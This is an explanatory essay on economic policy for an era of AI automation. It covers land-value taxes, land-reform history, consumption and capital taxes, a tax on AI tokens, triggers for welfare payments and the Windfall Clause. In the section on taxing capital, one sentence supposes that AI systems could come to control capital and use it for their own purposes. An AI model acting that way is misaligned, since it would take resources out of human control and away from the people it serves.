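Oil states also still need workers. Qvigstad estimated in 2011 that Norway's present and future labour was worth more than ten times its oil and oil fund combined. If the fund had replaced all other tax revenue, it would have run out in three years. So Norway shares its oil wealth among people who mostly support themselves and pay for their own government.

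Qatar is a closer match, because foreigners do most of the work there and the state still gives its citizens well-paid jobs and free services. This is evidence that rulers will share income with people who did little to produce it. The foreign workers receive far less even though the economy couldn't run without them, partly because the state can send them home. So being needed as a worker isn't enough to secure a good share, and it may not always be necessary. But Qatar's rulers still rely on their citizens to fill senior posts in the government and the army, whereas a ruler with AI officials and soldiers could do without them.

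## Land rents, land taxes and land reform

An AI company can respond to a tax by building its next data centre abroad, but a landowner can't move land. Because robots can't make much more land, landowners could gain a great deal if AI makes nearly everything else plentiful. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American journalist Henry George argued that progress generally enriches landowners, and he wanted governments to tax away the rent of land. Economists as different as Milton Friedman and Joseph Stiglitz have since endorsed the tax, according to Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*. It is less clear whether the tax could raise enough to matter after full automation, and whether a government could keep it in place.

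### Why progress can raise rents

The economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 why some land earns more than other land. Under his law of rent, a piece of land earns the difference between what people can produce on it and what they could produce on the best land still free.

Suppose a farmer can grow 100 sacks of wheat a year in the valley, 60 on the hillside and 30 on the moor. The valley is full, but the hillside still has free land. Since any farmer can keep 60 sacks by working there, valley landowners can charge 40 in rent. Better tools then double every harvest. If the hillside still has free land, farmers get 120 sacks and valley rent rises to 80, so both double. But if the population has grown and only the moor has free land, farmers get 60 sacks, the same as before. Rent rises to 140 in the valley and 60 on the hillside, so landowners take the whole gain.

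George first applied this reasoning to California, where he lived. In *What the Railroad Will Bring Us* (1868), published the year before the first railway across the United States opened, he predicted that the railway would enrich people who owned land, mines or established businesses and make those who had only their labour poorer. In some parts of the state, the price of land had already risen from a dollar an acre to at least fifteen within a year. Settlers who arrived late would have to pay rent, borrow or work for somebody else, and wages would fall as more people competed for jobs.

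George's best evidence came from the gold rush. In 1849 anyone could dig on unclaimed land, so restaurants in San Francisco had to pay their cooks $500 a month to keep them. The Comstock lode in Nevada was richer than those early diggings, but a few owners soon controlled it. George says its wealth went mostly into the price of the mines.

He wrote that if inventions removed the need for labour altogether, wages and interest would fall to nothing and everything would go to landowners as rent.

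George was wrong that progress could not raise wages in his own time. By Allen's figures, real wages in Britain more than doubled between 1840 and 1900. Railways were part of the reason, because together with steamships they brought cheap prairie wheat to Europe, which had the same effect as discovering more free hillside. Railways could therefore raise rents in San Francisco and lower them in the English countryside. Trammell and Patel add that most of the growth from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried. AI could also raise or lower rents, depending on whether it increases the demand for land faster than it makes new places useful.

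### How the tax works on one plot

In *Does Georgism Work?*, Lars Doucet, a declared follower of George, gives the example of a plot of land that costs $10,000 and rents for $500 a year, so a buyer earns 5 percent. If the government takes $400 of the rent every year, the owner keeps $100, and a buyer who still wants 5 percent will pay only $2,000. If the government takes the full $500, the price falls to almost nothing. Most supporters of the tax would take about 85 percent of the rent.

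The tenant still pays $500. The landlord can't pass on the tax because he was already charging as much as anyone would pay. If he asks for $900, the tenant leaves and the landlord owes $400 in tax on an empty plot. A tax on buildings, by contrast, would raise rents because landlords would put up fewer buildings.

A 2007 reform of local government in Denmark changed land tax rates in many places at once, which makes it a good test of whether owners bear the tax. Høj, Jørgensen and Schou (2018), in *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation*, found that property prices moved by about the full value of the expected change in future taxes, as they should if owners can't pass the tax on.

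Land has to be valued separately from whatever stands on it, which is difficult in practice. Trammell and Patel point out that nobody prices a farm separately from its irrigation system. In cities, assessors can use the prices of empty lots. Doucet compared a vacant lot in San Francisco, on sale for $1.99 million, with the house next door and concluded that land made up about three-quarters of the house's price. This method works less well where there are few empty lots.

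### Machines can multiply and land can't

If machines can do all the work and build more machines, neither workers nor equipment will be scarce for long. Things nobody can make, such as land and minerals, will eventually limit production. Machines and people will both need them, so a worker's wage may buy less housing even if it buys more of everything else.

A tax on these gains wouldn't reduce the amount of land, so a government could in principle compensate everyone who lost work without making landowners poorer than they were before AI. But the shortage may take a long time to arrive. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, expect the new technologies to save resources as well as labour.

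Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, included a land tax in his plan for sharing the gains (Altman, 2021). Each year, large companies would pay 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 percent of its value in cash. An American Equity Fund would distribute the cash and shares to every adult citizen. Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both values would double in ten years and that the taxes would reduce them by 15 percent. Under these assumptions, each adult would then receive about $13,500 a year, of which roughly $5,100 would come from land.

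Altman's figure of 15 percent for the fall in price looks too low for land. A buyer who wants to earn 5 percent after tax from the plot that brings in $500 a year would pay only about $6,670 for it. The tax would be about $167 a year, leaving $333, which is 5 percent of the price. The price would therefore fall by a third, and the payment from land would be nearer $4,000 than $5,100.

In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman explained that he proposed taxing companies and land partly because he thought a wealth tax on people would be too hard to administer. Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, called them good targets but worried that people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman answered that a yacht doesn't grow in value. Gale's worry applies much less to land, because if an owner sells a plot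 to buy a yacht, the plot's new owner owes the tax.

The plan would begin with small payments and reach the full 2.5 percent only after the economy had grown by half. Altman also wanted a constitutional amendment to limit how far voters could raise the tax. He told the GovAI audience that his economic and policy predictions were probably bad. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund that would get some of its money from AI companies and pay returns directly to citizens, according to Fortune (2026).

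### Would landlords absorb a basic income?

If everybody in a crowded city receives an extra $500 a month, landlords may raise rents by $500. Nobody has tested this with a permanent national basic income, but economists have studied who gains from housing subsidies.

- In Britain, the government cut the housing benefit available to new claimants in the 1990s. Stephen Gibbons and Alan Manning (2006), in *The Incidence of UK Housing Benefit*, estimated that landlords bore 60 to 66 percent of the cut by accepting lower rents.
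- In France, the government extended housing benefit to more poor households in the early 1990s. Fack (2006), in *Are Housing Benefit an Effective Way to Redistribute Income?*, found that each extra euro of benefit raised rents by 78 cents.
- In the United States, Susin (2002) compared 90 metropolitan areas in *Rent Vouchers and the Price of Low-Income Housing*. Vouchers appeared to raise rents by 16 percent for poor households that didn't have one. These households lost $8.2 billion in total, while voucher holders gained $5.8 billion.
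- Eriksen and Ross (2015), in *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing*, looked at a later expansion of the American programme and found no effect on rents overall. Rents did rise for homes priced near the voucher limit in cities where it was hard to build.

Landlords would probably capture a smaller share of a basic income than they did of these subsidies. Housing benefit can only be spent on housing, and a tenant whose benefit rises with the rent has little reason to bargain. People can spend cash on anything, and they keep it if they move to a cheaper town. If they spend a third of the extra $500 on housing, and landlords capture three-quarters of that, landlords gain $125. Full automation might reduce the landlords' share further, because people who no longer commute to a job have more choice about where to live.

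How much landlords gain also depends on whether anyone can build more housing. Suppose a town has 100 flats renting at $1,000 a month, and more than 100 households would each put the whole $500 towards rent to live there. If nobody can build, the rent rises to $1,500. If builders can make a profit on new flats at $1,100, rents can't stay above that for long, and landlords end up with $100 of the $500.

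Governments can make building easier. In 2016, Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land. *The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland* (Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips, 2023) found that construction rose strongly in the affected areas.

Planning rules would matter more if robots made building cheap. Altman expects that robots will one day build a house on land you already own for little more than the cost of renting the robots. Suppose a house sells for $500,000, with $300,000 for building and $200,000 for land, and robots cut the building cost to $100,000. If people can build freely, competition pushes the price towards $300,000. But if planning rules fix the number of houses, buyers still bid $500,000 and the land becomes worth $400,000, so the landowner gains the full $200,000 that the robots saved.

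### Taxing the plot before or after its price rises

A land tax is much easier to introduce before people expect rents to rise. Ann owns the $10,000 plot, and the government passes a law to take any rent above $500 a year. Nobody expects the rent to rise, so the price stays at $10,000 and Ann loses nothing. If AI later raises the rent to $2,000, the government collects $1,500 a year.

Now suppose the government waits. Once buyers expect a rent of $2,000, the price rises to $40,000. Ann sells to Ben, who puts down his savings of $10,000 and borrows the other $30,000. If the government then passes the same law, the plot's value falls back to $10,000, and Ben loses his savings and still owes $30,000. Ann, who made the whole gain, pays nothing. Buyers like Ben will understandably fight the tax. The government could compensate him with $30,000, but that is as much as the tax on his plot is worth.

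If buyers see a one-in-ten chance that the rent will soon reach $2,000, they will pay $13,000 for the plot, and the law will cost the plot's owner $3,000. Opposition to the law therefore grows as people come to expect the change. In California, land prices jumped before the railway arrived because speculators expected it to bring growth. The easiest time to tax land may likewise end well before full automation.

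Acting before anyone owns the land is easier still. San Francisco inherited a large area of public land from the Mexican town it grew out of. George thought the city could have offered it as free or nearly free homesteads if it had acted in time, but a few people acquired most of it. Radio frequencies and satellite orbits, which Doucet also counts as land in George's sense, are modern examples.

Britain tried an early tax of this kind, and it failed. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed a duty of 20 percent on increases in the value of land after April of that year. Owners would pay when they sold, and heirs would pay when an owner died. Like Ann, owners would keep the value their land already had. He also proposed a small yearly duty on undeveloped land and two other duties. The House of Lords, which was full of landowners, rejected the whole budget, and it passed in 1910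 only after a general election.

The government then had to value almost every property in the country. Owners challenged the valuations, court rulings in 1914 made some of the duties nearly impossible to collect, and the First World War stopped most of the remaining work. The duties cost more to administer than they raised. Parliament repealed nearly all of them in 1920, when Lloyd George himself was prime minister, leading a mostly Conservative coalition. A Labour government passed a new land tax in 1931, but its successor suspended the tax before it raised any money.

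Part of the trouble was the design, because a tax on future increases brings in little at first, while the valuers must be paid immediately. Opponents could complain about the expense, and no group of voters received a cheque that they would have missed. Altman's idea of making small payments from the start would help with this, just as Alaska's dividend seems to have helped protect its fund.

The struggle over the budget did produce one lasting reform when Parliament took away the Lords' power to block tax bills in 1911. Land taxes have lasted in other countries, including Denmark and Australia, though Doucet acknowledges that Australia's fall far short of taking the whole rent. Britain's experience shows that even a tax that spares existing land values can fail, so acting early improves the odds but doesn't guarantee that the tax will survive.

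### How much could land pay for?

Trammell and Patel doubt that land taxes could raise much, because natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income. That share is much lower than in the distant past, and there is little sign of it recovering. A tax can't take more than the whole rent, since nobody would want to own a plot that earns $500 in rent if the tax on it were $600. So even a perfect tax on natural resources would redistribute about 5 percent of income, and the owners of machines could keep most of the rest.

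Trammell and Patel think George's prediction may eventually come true. If robot factories and solar panels filled the world, land would be scarce and the share of income going to natural resources would presumably approach 100 percent. But they expect this share could stay low for a long time before then, so they disagree with George mostly about when land will become scarcer than machines.

The 5 percent share leaves out most of the value of urban land and, according to a footnote, would be much higher with it included. Doucet collected estimates of the value of all land in the United States in 2020, which range from $19 trillion to $65 trillion. At a return of 5 percent, that would mean rents of between 4.5 and 15 percent of national output. One study he cites put Australian land rents at 70 to 75 percent of what all the country's other taxes raised. He also quotes the economist Paul Krugman,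 who accepts the theory but doubts that taxing land could fund a modern welfare state.

Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017), in *No Price Like Home*, tracked house prices in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. Adjusted for inflation, prices hardly rose until the middle of the twentieth century and then climbed steeply. Rising land prices explain about 80 percent of the increase since the Second World War.

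This might not continue. Much of the value of city land and ordinary houses comes from being near other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less after full automation. If capital could move perfectly freely, they say, the most that land taxes could raise would fall back to about 5 percent of income. But people may still want to live near friends and good restaurants, and they will have more money to bid for the best places. So land in attractive cities could hold its value while land in cheap suburbs loses it. Driverless cars might also keep land prices down by opening up new land, as Knoll and her co-authors suggest railways and steamships did before the war.

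Even 5 percent could be a lot of money. In the imaginary country whose income grew from $50 million to $5 billion, it would come to $250,000 for each of the 1,000 inhabitants, five times what they used to earn. The ten owners of the machines would still have about $475 million each. A land tax would end poverty there but hardly reduce inequality, and it would give people no more control over the machines. If the country's income had only doubled, the same tax would pay everyone just $5,000.

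### Who held the land when the technology came

Several countries changed who owned the land shortly before or during a large improvement in farming. Their experience helps test whether early ownership determines who gains.

Enclosure in England favoured people who already had land. Between 1750 and 1830 Parliament passed thousands of enclosure acts, which divided villages' shared fields and pastures into private holdings. An act needed the support of those who owned most of the land by value, so a few large owners could outweigh everyone else. People who had grazed a cow on the common by custom, without a legal right, usually got nothing. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2022) found that enclosure led to significantly higher crop yields and more unequal landholding. Early property reform can therefore make a country richer but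 its wealth less widely shared, if the people who stand to lose have no say in it.

Under British rule, landlords collected the land tax from peasants in some Indian districts, while in others the government dealt directly with farmers or villages. India abolished the landlords' rights in the 1950s. From the mid-1960s, the Green Revolution brought high-yielding seeds, fertiliser and more irrigation. Banerjee and Iyer (2005), in *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, found that farm yields after independence were about 16 percent higher in districts where landlords had not collected the tax, and that the gap opened mainly after the new seeds arrived. They suggest that old conflicts over land left the former landlord areas less able to organise public investment.

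If so, the effects of unequal ownership can outlast the ownership, which is a strong reason to act early. But Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen (2013), in *On the Colonial Origins of Agricultural Development in India*, argued that Banerjee and Iyer had misclassified the districts of one large province, and that correcting the error eliminates the advantage in farming.

Reformers' favourite cases are Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. After the Second World War, all three governments made landlords sell most of their rented land and resold it cheaply to the tenants. The three countries then industrialised quickly, with much less inequality than most developing countries, and many writers credit land reform with both the growth and the equality.

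Kim and Wang are more sceptical about land reform's effect on growth. In *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950–1961*, they compared townships by how much land the government had redistributed. Selling public land to farmers raised rice yields, but breaking up private estates, the most famous part of the reform, did not. Breaking up the estates does seem to have moved some people into factory work. They estimate that redistribution accounts for only about a sixth of the rise in rice yields over the period.

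This weakens the claim that land reform made Taiwan rich more than it weakens the claim that land reform spread the gains. Tenants had often paid around half their main crop in rent, so a family that came to own its field was much better off even if it grew no more rice than before. It also kept whatever it gained later from better seeds and fertiliser. The government compensated Taiwan's landlords too, paying 30 percent of the compensation in shares of state companies.

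The reforms also depended on unusual politics, and in each case landlords were briefly too weak to stop the government. American occupiers pushed Japan's reform through. Taiwan's government had just arrived from mainland China and had no political obligations to the island's landlords. South Korea's government faced a communist rival in the North that had already given land to peasants. Inflation then wiped out much of the value of the compensation that Japanese and Korean landlords received.

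## Taxes and welfare payments when wages shrink

Governments in rich countries spend far more than a land tax is likely to raise, and they get much of the money by taxing work. Income tax and social insurance contributions provide roughly half of tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If wages shrink, this revenue will shrink too, just as more people need support. OpenAI warned in April 2026 that the taxes that fund American state pensions, health cover for the poor, food aid and housing assistance could collapse (Lichtenberg, *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, 2026).

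Many welfare payments also depend on having worked. An American usually needs ten years of employment to qualify for a Social Security pension, and unemployment benefit goes to people who have recently lost a job. Somebody who left school after the jobs had gone would get neither. Governments attach such conditions partly to encourage work. But Korinek and Lockwood cite a result by Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs that once wages collapse, a government should make payments depend on work only if work has benefits that people overlook or that go to others, such as a daily routine or political stability.

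### Would a larger economy fill the gap?

In a country with a national income of 100, of which workers earn 60, a 30 percent tax on wages raises 18. If workers' share falls to 10 percent and national income stays the same, the tax raises only 3. But if national income grows sixfold as their share falls, workers still earn 60 and the tax still raises 18.

This reply works if the economy grows as fast as labour's share shrinks and the government has no new costs. It fails if the growth comes late. If labour's share has halved to 30 percent but the economy has grown by only half, the tax raises 13.5 instead of 18. The reply also fails if fewer people earn the wages. Suppose half of the workers in the sixfold economy earn the whole 60 and the other half have no jobs. Replacing the old wages of the jobless costs 30 a year, so the government needs 48 but raises only 18. The country can easily afford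 48, which is only 8 percent of its new income, but a tax on wages would have to take 80 percent of them.

Korinek and Lockwood give a formula for the most that a wage tax could raise, given that people work less as the tax rises. If each 1 percent cut in take-home pay makes people work half a percent less, the maximum is 46 percent of national income when labour's share of that income is 60 percent. When labour's share is 10 percent, the maximum is 9.5 percent, which would require a 95 percent tax on wages.

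### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, wages shrink but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments should then rely mainly on consumption taxes, such as the value-added tax that shops and their suppliers collect in most countries.

A woman with $1 million in savings and no job pays no tax on wages, but she pays a consumption tax whenever she spends. If the tax adds 25 percent to prices, her $1 million buys goods worth $800,000. If she invests the money and doubles it first, she can buy goods worth $1.6 million instead of $2 million. She loses a fifth either way, so the tax gives her no reason to save less. A tax on investment returns would discourage saving, because it takes a larger share the longer she saves. The consumption tax works like a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 percent tax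 on existing wealth.

Today a consumption tax also discourages work, because it reduces what wages can buy, and this limits how high the rate can sensibly go. That limit disappears once nobody works for a living. At a rate of 900 percent, an owner who spent $10 million would get goods worth $1 million, and the government could divide the other $9 million equally among everyone. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, people's consumption approaches equality as the rate rises.

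In practice, governments would have to set the rate much lower, because people would avoid the tax by buying on the black market, spending their money abroad or making things at home, which would be especially easy for Carvalho's family with its household robots. But a consumption tax could still raise a lot of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a rate of about 37.5 percent could replace all current American taxes, and several European countries already charge 25 percent on most goods.

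### Taxing capital that nobody spends

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, people consume only a small part of what the economy produces. Either a few owners already have everything they want and invest their profits in more data centres, or AI systems control the capital and use it for their own purposes. A consumption tax would miss most of this output, so governments would have to tax the capital directly.

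The government must then decide how much of a growing stock to take each year. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4 percent a year.

Suppose the capital is worth 100 and people take 4 to live on, leaving 96 to grow. If they took 5 this year, they would consume 25 percent more now, but only 95 would be left to grow, so they would consume about 1.04 percent less in every later year. People who discount the future by 4 percent a year give all later years together 24 times the weight of this year, and 24 times 1.04 percent is 25 percent. The gain and the loss cancel, so they can't do better by taking more or less than 4. The growth rate doesn't matter, because leaving 1 percent less capital means consuming 1 percent less later, however fast the capital grows.

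The 4 percent tax applies to the whole stock of capital, not the profits. If the capital earns 20 percent a year, the tax takes about a quarter of what it earns. The best rate also depends on how much extra income matters to people who will be rich anyway. If it matters less than the simplest version of the model assumes, people should take more now. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11 percent for capital that grows at 20 percent a year.

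The calculation assumes that a government can make the owners of nearly the entire economy pay, and people who want early reform doubt that it can. Corporate taxes might provide a legal starting point, but they currently let companies deduct depreciation and interest. Those deductions exempt much of the return that the tax in the calculation is meant to cover.

Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing robots or computing hardware in the first stage, for much the same reason Albrecht gives for not taxing new investment while people still work. Some people in the AI industry would tax capital sooner. OpenAI wants to shift taxes from payrolls towards corporate income and capital gains, though Lichtenberg notes that its paper gives no corporate tax rate. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, would tax capital gains at the same rate as wages and exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from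 federal income tax.

### Which taxes would reduce inequality?

Growiec and colleagues compare a wider range of policies in their September 2026 model. Production in the model requires physical capital, including computers and robots, and instructions, which can come from people or AI. The owners of the scarcest input earn the most.

As long as AI is only a tool, or can do some essential tasks but not others, human thinking remains scarce, and inequality rises for a while and then falls back towards its old level. Once AI can do every essential task, human thinking loses its value. The owners of AI software may earn a lot at first, but software doesn't stay scarce because companies can copy it onto any suitable hardware. Computers and robots do stay scarce, so nearly all income ends up with their owners.

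The table gives the long-run effects, which have the same direction whether automation is partial or complete. Governments pay out the revenue from each tax or permit as a basic income.

| Policy | Inequality in ownership | Inequality in income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing hardware | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
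| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI services | Unchanged | Unchanged |

An equal payment to everyone changes nothing by itself on the measure Growiec and colleagues use, so the effect of a basic income depends on who pays for it. They also warn that a fixed payment would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy, so they say payments should rise with income from capital. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that governments cap the number of robots and computers and auction permits to build them. The permits would be harder to evade than a tax, because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

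A consumption tax is less effective here than a capital tax because it falls on everyone's spending, including what people buy with their basic income. Korinek and Lockwood prefer the consumption tax because it doesn't discourage investment. Growiec and colleagues largely leave out how taxes affect investment, so the two papers disagree less than their rankings of the taxes suggest.

The poor result for taxes on AI services depends on the assumption that each input earns roughly what it contributes. As long as one company had the only superintelligent model, it could charge far more than that, and taxing its sales would then keep raising money.

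### A tax on tokens

AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that is often part of a word. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on these charges. The revenue would go to the country where the customer lives, so countries without AI companies would receive some too.

The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would apply only to final consumers, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. This protects investment, but it exempts a law firm that replaces its clerks with AI. Irwin and colleagues present their proposal as a kind of robot tax, which is supposed to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but with this exemption it would hardly affect the firm's decision to replace its clerks.

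AI companies would also have reasons to cheat. They could split the same text into fewer tokens in their reports, or hide the tokens that a model uses while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose requiring the cloud companies that run the models to check these reports against their own records. If that failed, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model.

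Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't yet solved the technical problems with the record checks or the standard amounts. The remaining option is inspections, which companies will resist to protect their trade secrets. Google runs its own models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. A business could also avoid buying tokens by running a freely available model on its own computers, and there is no good way to detect this yet.

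The tax is also vulnerable to foreign pressure. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American digital services, and could do so again. Irwin and colleagues hope that a large bloc such as the European Union could resist. They would phase in the tax only once AI profits reached transformative levels, partly to avoid slowing innovation.

### What takes years to prepare

A government can change a tax rate or the size of a payment within weeks if the systems already exist. Building them takes much longer. Australia announced its national consumption tax in August 1998 and began collecting it in July 2000. The United States has no such federal tax. Britain announced in 2010 that it would merge six benefits into one called Universal Credit, planned to finish by 2017, and was still moving people onto it in 2025.

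To pay everyone, a government needs a list of its residents and a way to reach each of them. The American tax agency already had most people's details when it sent out emergency payments during the pandemic. The people hardest to reach are those who file no tax return and have no bank account, and they often need the money most.

Private AI companies are harder to value than listed ones, because the stock market prices a listed company every day, while a private one may get a price only when it raises money. Profits from luck and risk can also look like economic rent. Suppose ten companies each invest $1 billion, nine lose everything and the tenth gets back $12 billion. The tenth looks very profitable, but the ten together earned only 20 percent. To tax the rent but not the reward for risk, a tax office also needs good records of the failures.

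The American law that broke Swiss banking secrecy passed in 2010, but the United States began withholding money under it only in 2014. More than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax in October 2021, and the first of them began applying it in 2024.

Governments can borrow while they build these systems, as they do in recessions, so a few bad years needn't be a disaster. But if Drago and Laine are right that full automation could happen within one election cycle, a government that started preparing only when wages collapsed might not finish until after the transition was over. Preparing early is also much cheaper than paying a basic income early, and people who want to postpone redistribution have less reason to oppose it than any other early reform.

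### Laws that wait for a threshold

Like Bores and Anthropic, OpenAI wants some support to start only when an economic measure crosses a threshold. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests first making sure that existing programmes such as unemployment insurance work properly. The government would then define extra support, including cash, training and insurance against lower wages, that would expand automatically when disruption from AI passed a set level. OpenAI also wants health cover, pensions and training to follow workers from job to job.

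OpenAI describes the proposals in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory". Lichtenberg quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calling the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

Korinek and Juelfs would start with a small basic income and increase it as labour loses value. Bourne's cost estimate for $1,000 a month implies that paying every American $50 a month would cost about $185 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of the federal budget. Nobody could live on $50 a month, but the government would have to find and pay everyone, so it could fix mistakes before people depended on the money.

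### Which number should set it off?

The unemployment rate is familiar and published quickly, but it rises in every recession, whatever the cause. It also leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and it can stay low while wages fall.

Labour's share of income is closer to what people worry about. In the United States it fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

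The fall in labour's share of US national income doesn't show that AI is replacing workers. Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in a speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, long before companies had useful AI (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). A report on GDN Online lists weaker unions and the movement of factories abroad among the causes.

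Recent figures are hard to interpret too. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while hourly pay rose at 2.8 percent. AI may have contributed, but employers may also have found better uses for the staff they had. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) mentions both possibilities for the previous quarter, and national figures can't separate them. The AI boom could even lower labour's share without replacing any workers, for example if a chip maker doubles its profits by selling to data centres. Better evidence would come from comparing firms or occupations that use a lot of AI with similar ones that don't.

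A trigger may not need to identify the cause, since people without wages need help whatever took their jobs, but it does need a reliable number. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a first estimate of 54.1 percent for labour's share in the first quarter of 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported a June revision to 53.7 percent. A law that applied when the share fell below 54 percent would have taken effect only because of the revision.

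The choice of measure matters even more. Pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This figure is lower than the Bureau's partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work. A threshold of 50 percent would have triggered payments under this measure but not under the Bureau's. A four-quarter average of a precisely defined measure would cause fewer false alarms but respond more slowly.

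### Does the tax system need changing at all?

Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low rates and simple rules, argue in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026) that a century of labour-saving inventions left the division of income between workers and owners roughly stable. They see no reason to abandon sound tax policy because of speculation about jobs. They think taxes on tokens or computing would penalise a new technology, while existing taxes already collect some of the gains from AI. Loudoun County in Virginia lowered residents' tax burdens in 2025, partly because of property taxes on its data centres, and investors who sell AI shares at a profit may owe capital gains tax.

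Bunn and Muresiano's best example is Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. Few eligible people use it, partly because it is hard to prove that trade caused a particular layoff. Proving that AI caused one would be just as hard, so they would improve ordinary unemployment insurance instead. This is a good reason to drop "AI-driven" from the conditions in OpenAI's plan.

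They are also right that the labour market always has high turnover. They count about 63 million quits, layoffs and retirements in 2025, more than 5 million a month. Lichtenberg cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was cutting roughly 16,000 jobs a month in early 2026.

Bunn and Muresiano's claim that the division of income is stable is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's figures, even allowing for their different measure, which subtracts the wear and tear on equipment. Capital gains tax applies only when people sell, and American law wipes out the income tax on the gain if they keep the shares until they die. Unemployment insurance helps people between jobs, but not those who will never have one. Bunn and Muresiano make a strong case against special taxes today, when most people still work, but offer little for an economy in which most people don't.

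### Gaming and repeal

Whoever would have to pay under a trigger has a reason to keep the statistic it relies on from crossing the threshold. A government could put jobless people on training schemes so that they no longer counted as unemployed. If a tax applied only to AI companies above a certain size, a company could split in two to avoid it. Politicians can also pressure statisticians. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. Using several independent sources of data would make such interference harder.

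Legislators can more simply repeal a tax before it takes effect. In 2010 Congress passed a tax on expensive employer health plans that was due to start in 2018. Employers and unions fought it, and Congress postponed it twice before repealing it in 2019, so it never raised any money. Automatic rules that pay voters have lasted longer, such as the one that has raised Social Security pensions with prices since 1975. If a law promised both a future tax on AI and a future basic income, Congress might therefore repeal the tax and keep the payments, and the government would have to borrow to make them. Paying the basic income only out of that tax would give voters a reason to defend the tax as well.

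A law passed in advance is useful even if Congress can repeal it, because the richest companies in the world would then have to persuade Congress to cancel payments that voters expect. Without the law, people who have lost their jobs would have to persuade Congress to pass a new tax on those companies. The law's advantage lasts only as long as voters matter to Congress, so the threshold that triggers the payments should be one that the economy will cross while most people still have work.

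## Public funds, company shares and pledges arranged in advance

A future tax on AI companies raises nothing if Congress repeals it before it starts. Congress or the companies could instead create a claim on the companies' wealth now, through shares or a binding pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. American politicians and business leaders proposed several such transfers in 2026, ranging from one share per child to half of the AI industry.

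### Why an early claim is easier to get

Suppose twenty companies are racing to build superintelligence, each has the same chance of winning, and the winner will be worth $10 trillion. The government wants a tenth of the winner. If the government asks before the race is over, each company faces a one-in-twenty chance of paying $1 trillion, an expected cost of $50 billion. If it asks afterwards, the winner has to give up $1 trillion and could sensibly spend almost that much on lobbyists and lawyers to keep it.

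The public receives $1 trillion either way, but the companies have less reason to fight an early claim. They may also sign more readily if all their rivals sign, because then none of them falls behind.

The cost of a stake in the leading AI companies rises as the likely winners emerge. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in 2023, which made 5 percent of it worth about $200 million. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Diamandis (2026) puts the same 5 percent at $75 billion to $100 billion. The best time to ask these companies for a share has probably passed, although today's prices could still look low if superintelligence multiplies them again.

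### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a Windfall Clause, a promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach a substantial fraction of world output. The share given away rises in bands, like income tax rates. In an illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of any profits above that.

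Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company makes a profit of $2 trillion. It would give nothing from the first $100 billion, $9 billion from the next $900 billion and $200 billion from the last $1 trillion, a total of $209 billion. The table shows the amount given at other profit levels, divided among 8 billion people.

| Yearly profit | Amount given away | Share of profit | Per person worldwide |
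|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 0.9% | $1 |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10% | $26 |
| $10 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 18% | $226 |
| $50 trillion | $21.8 trillion | 44% | $2,726 |

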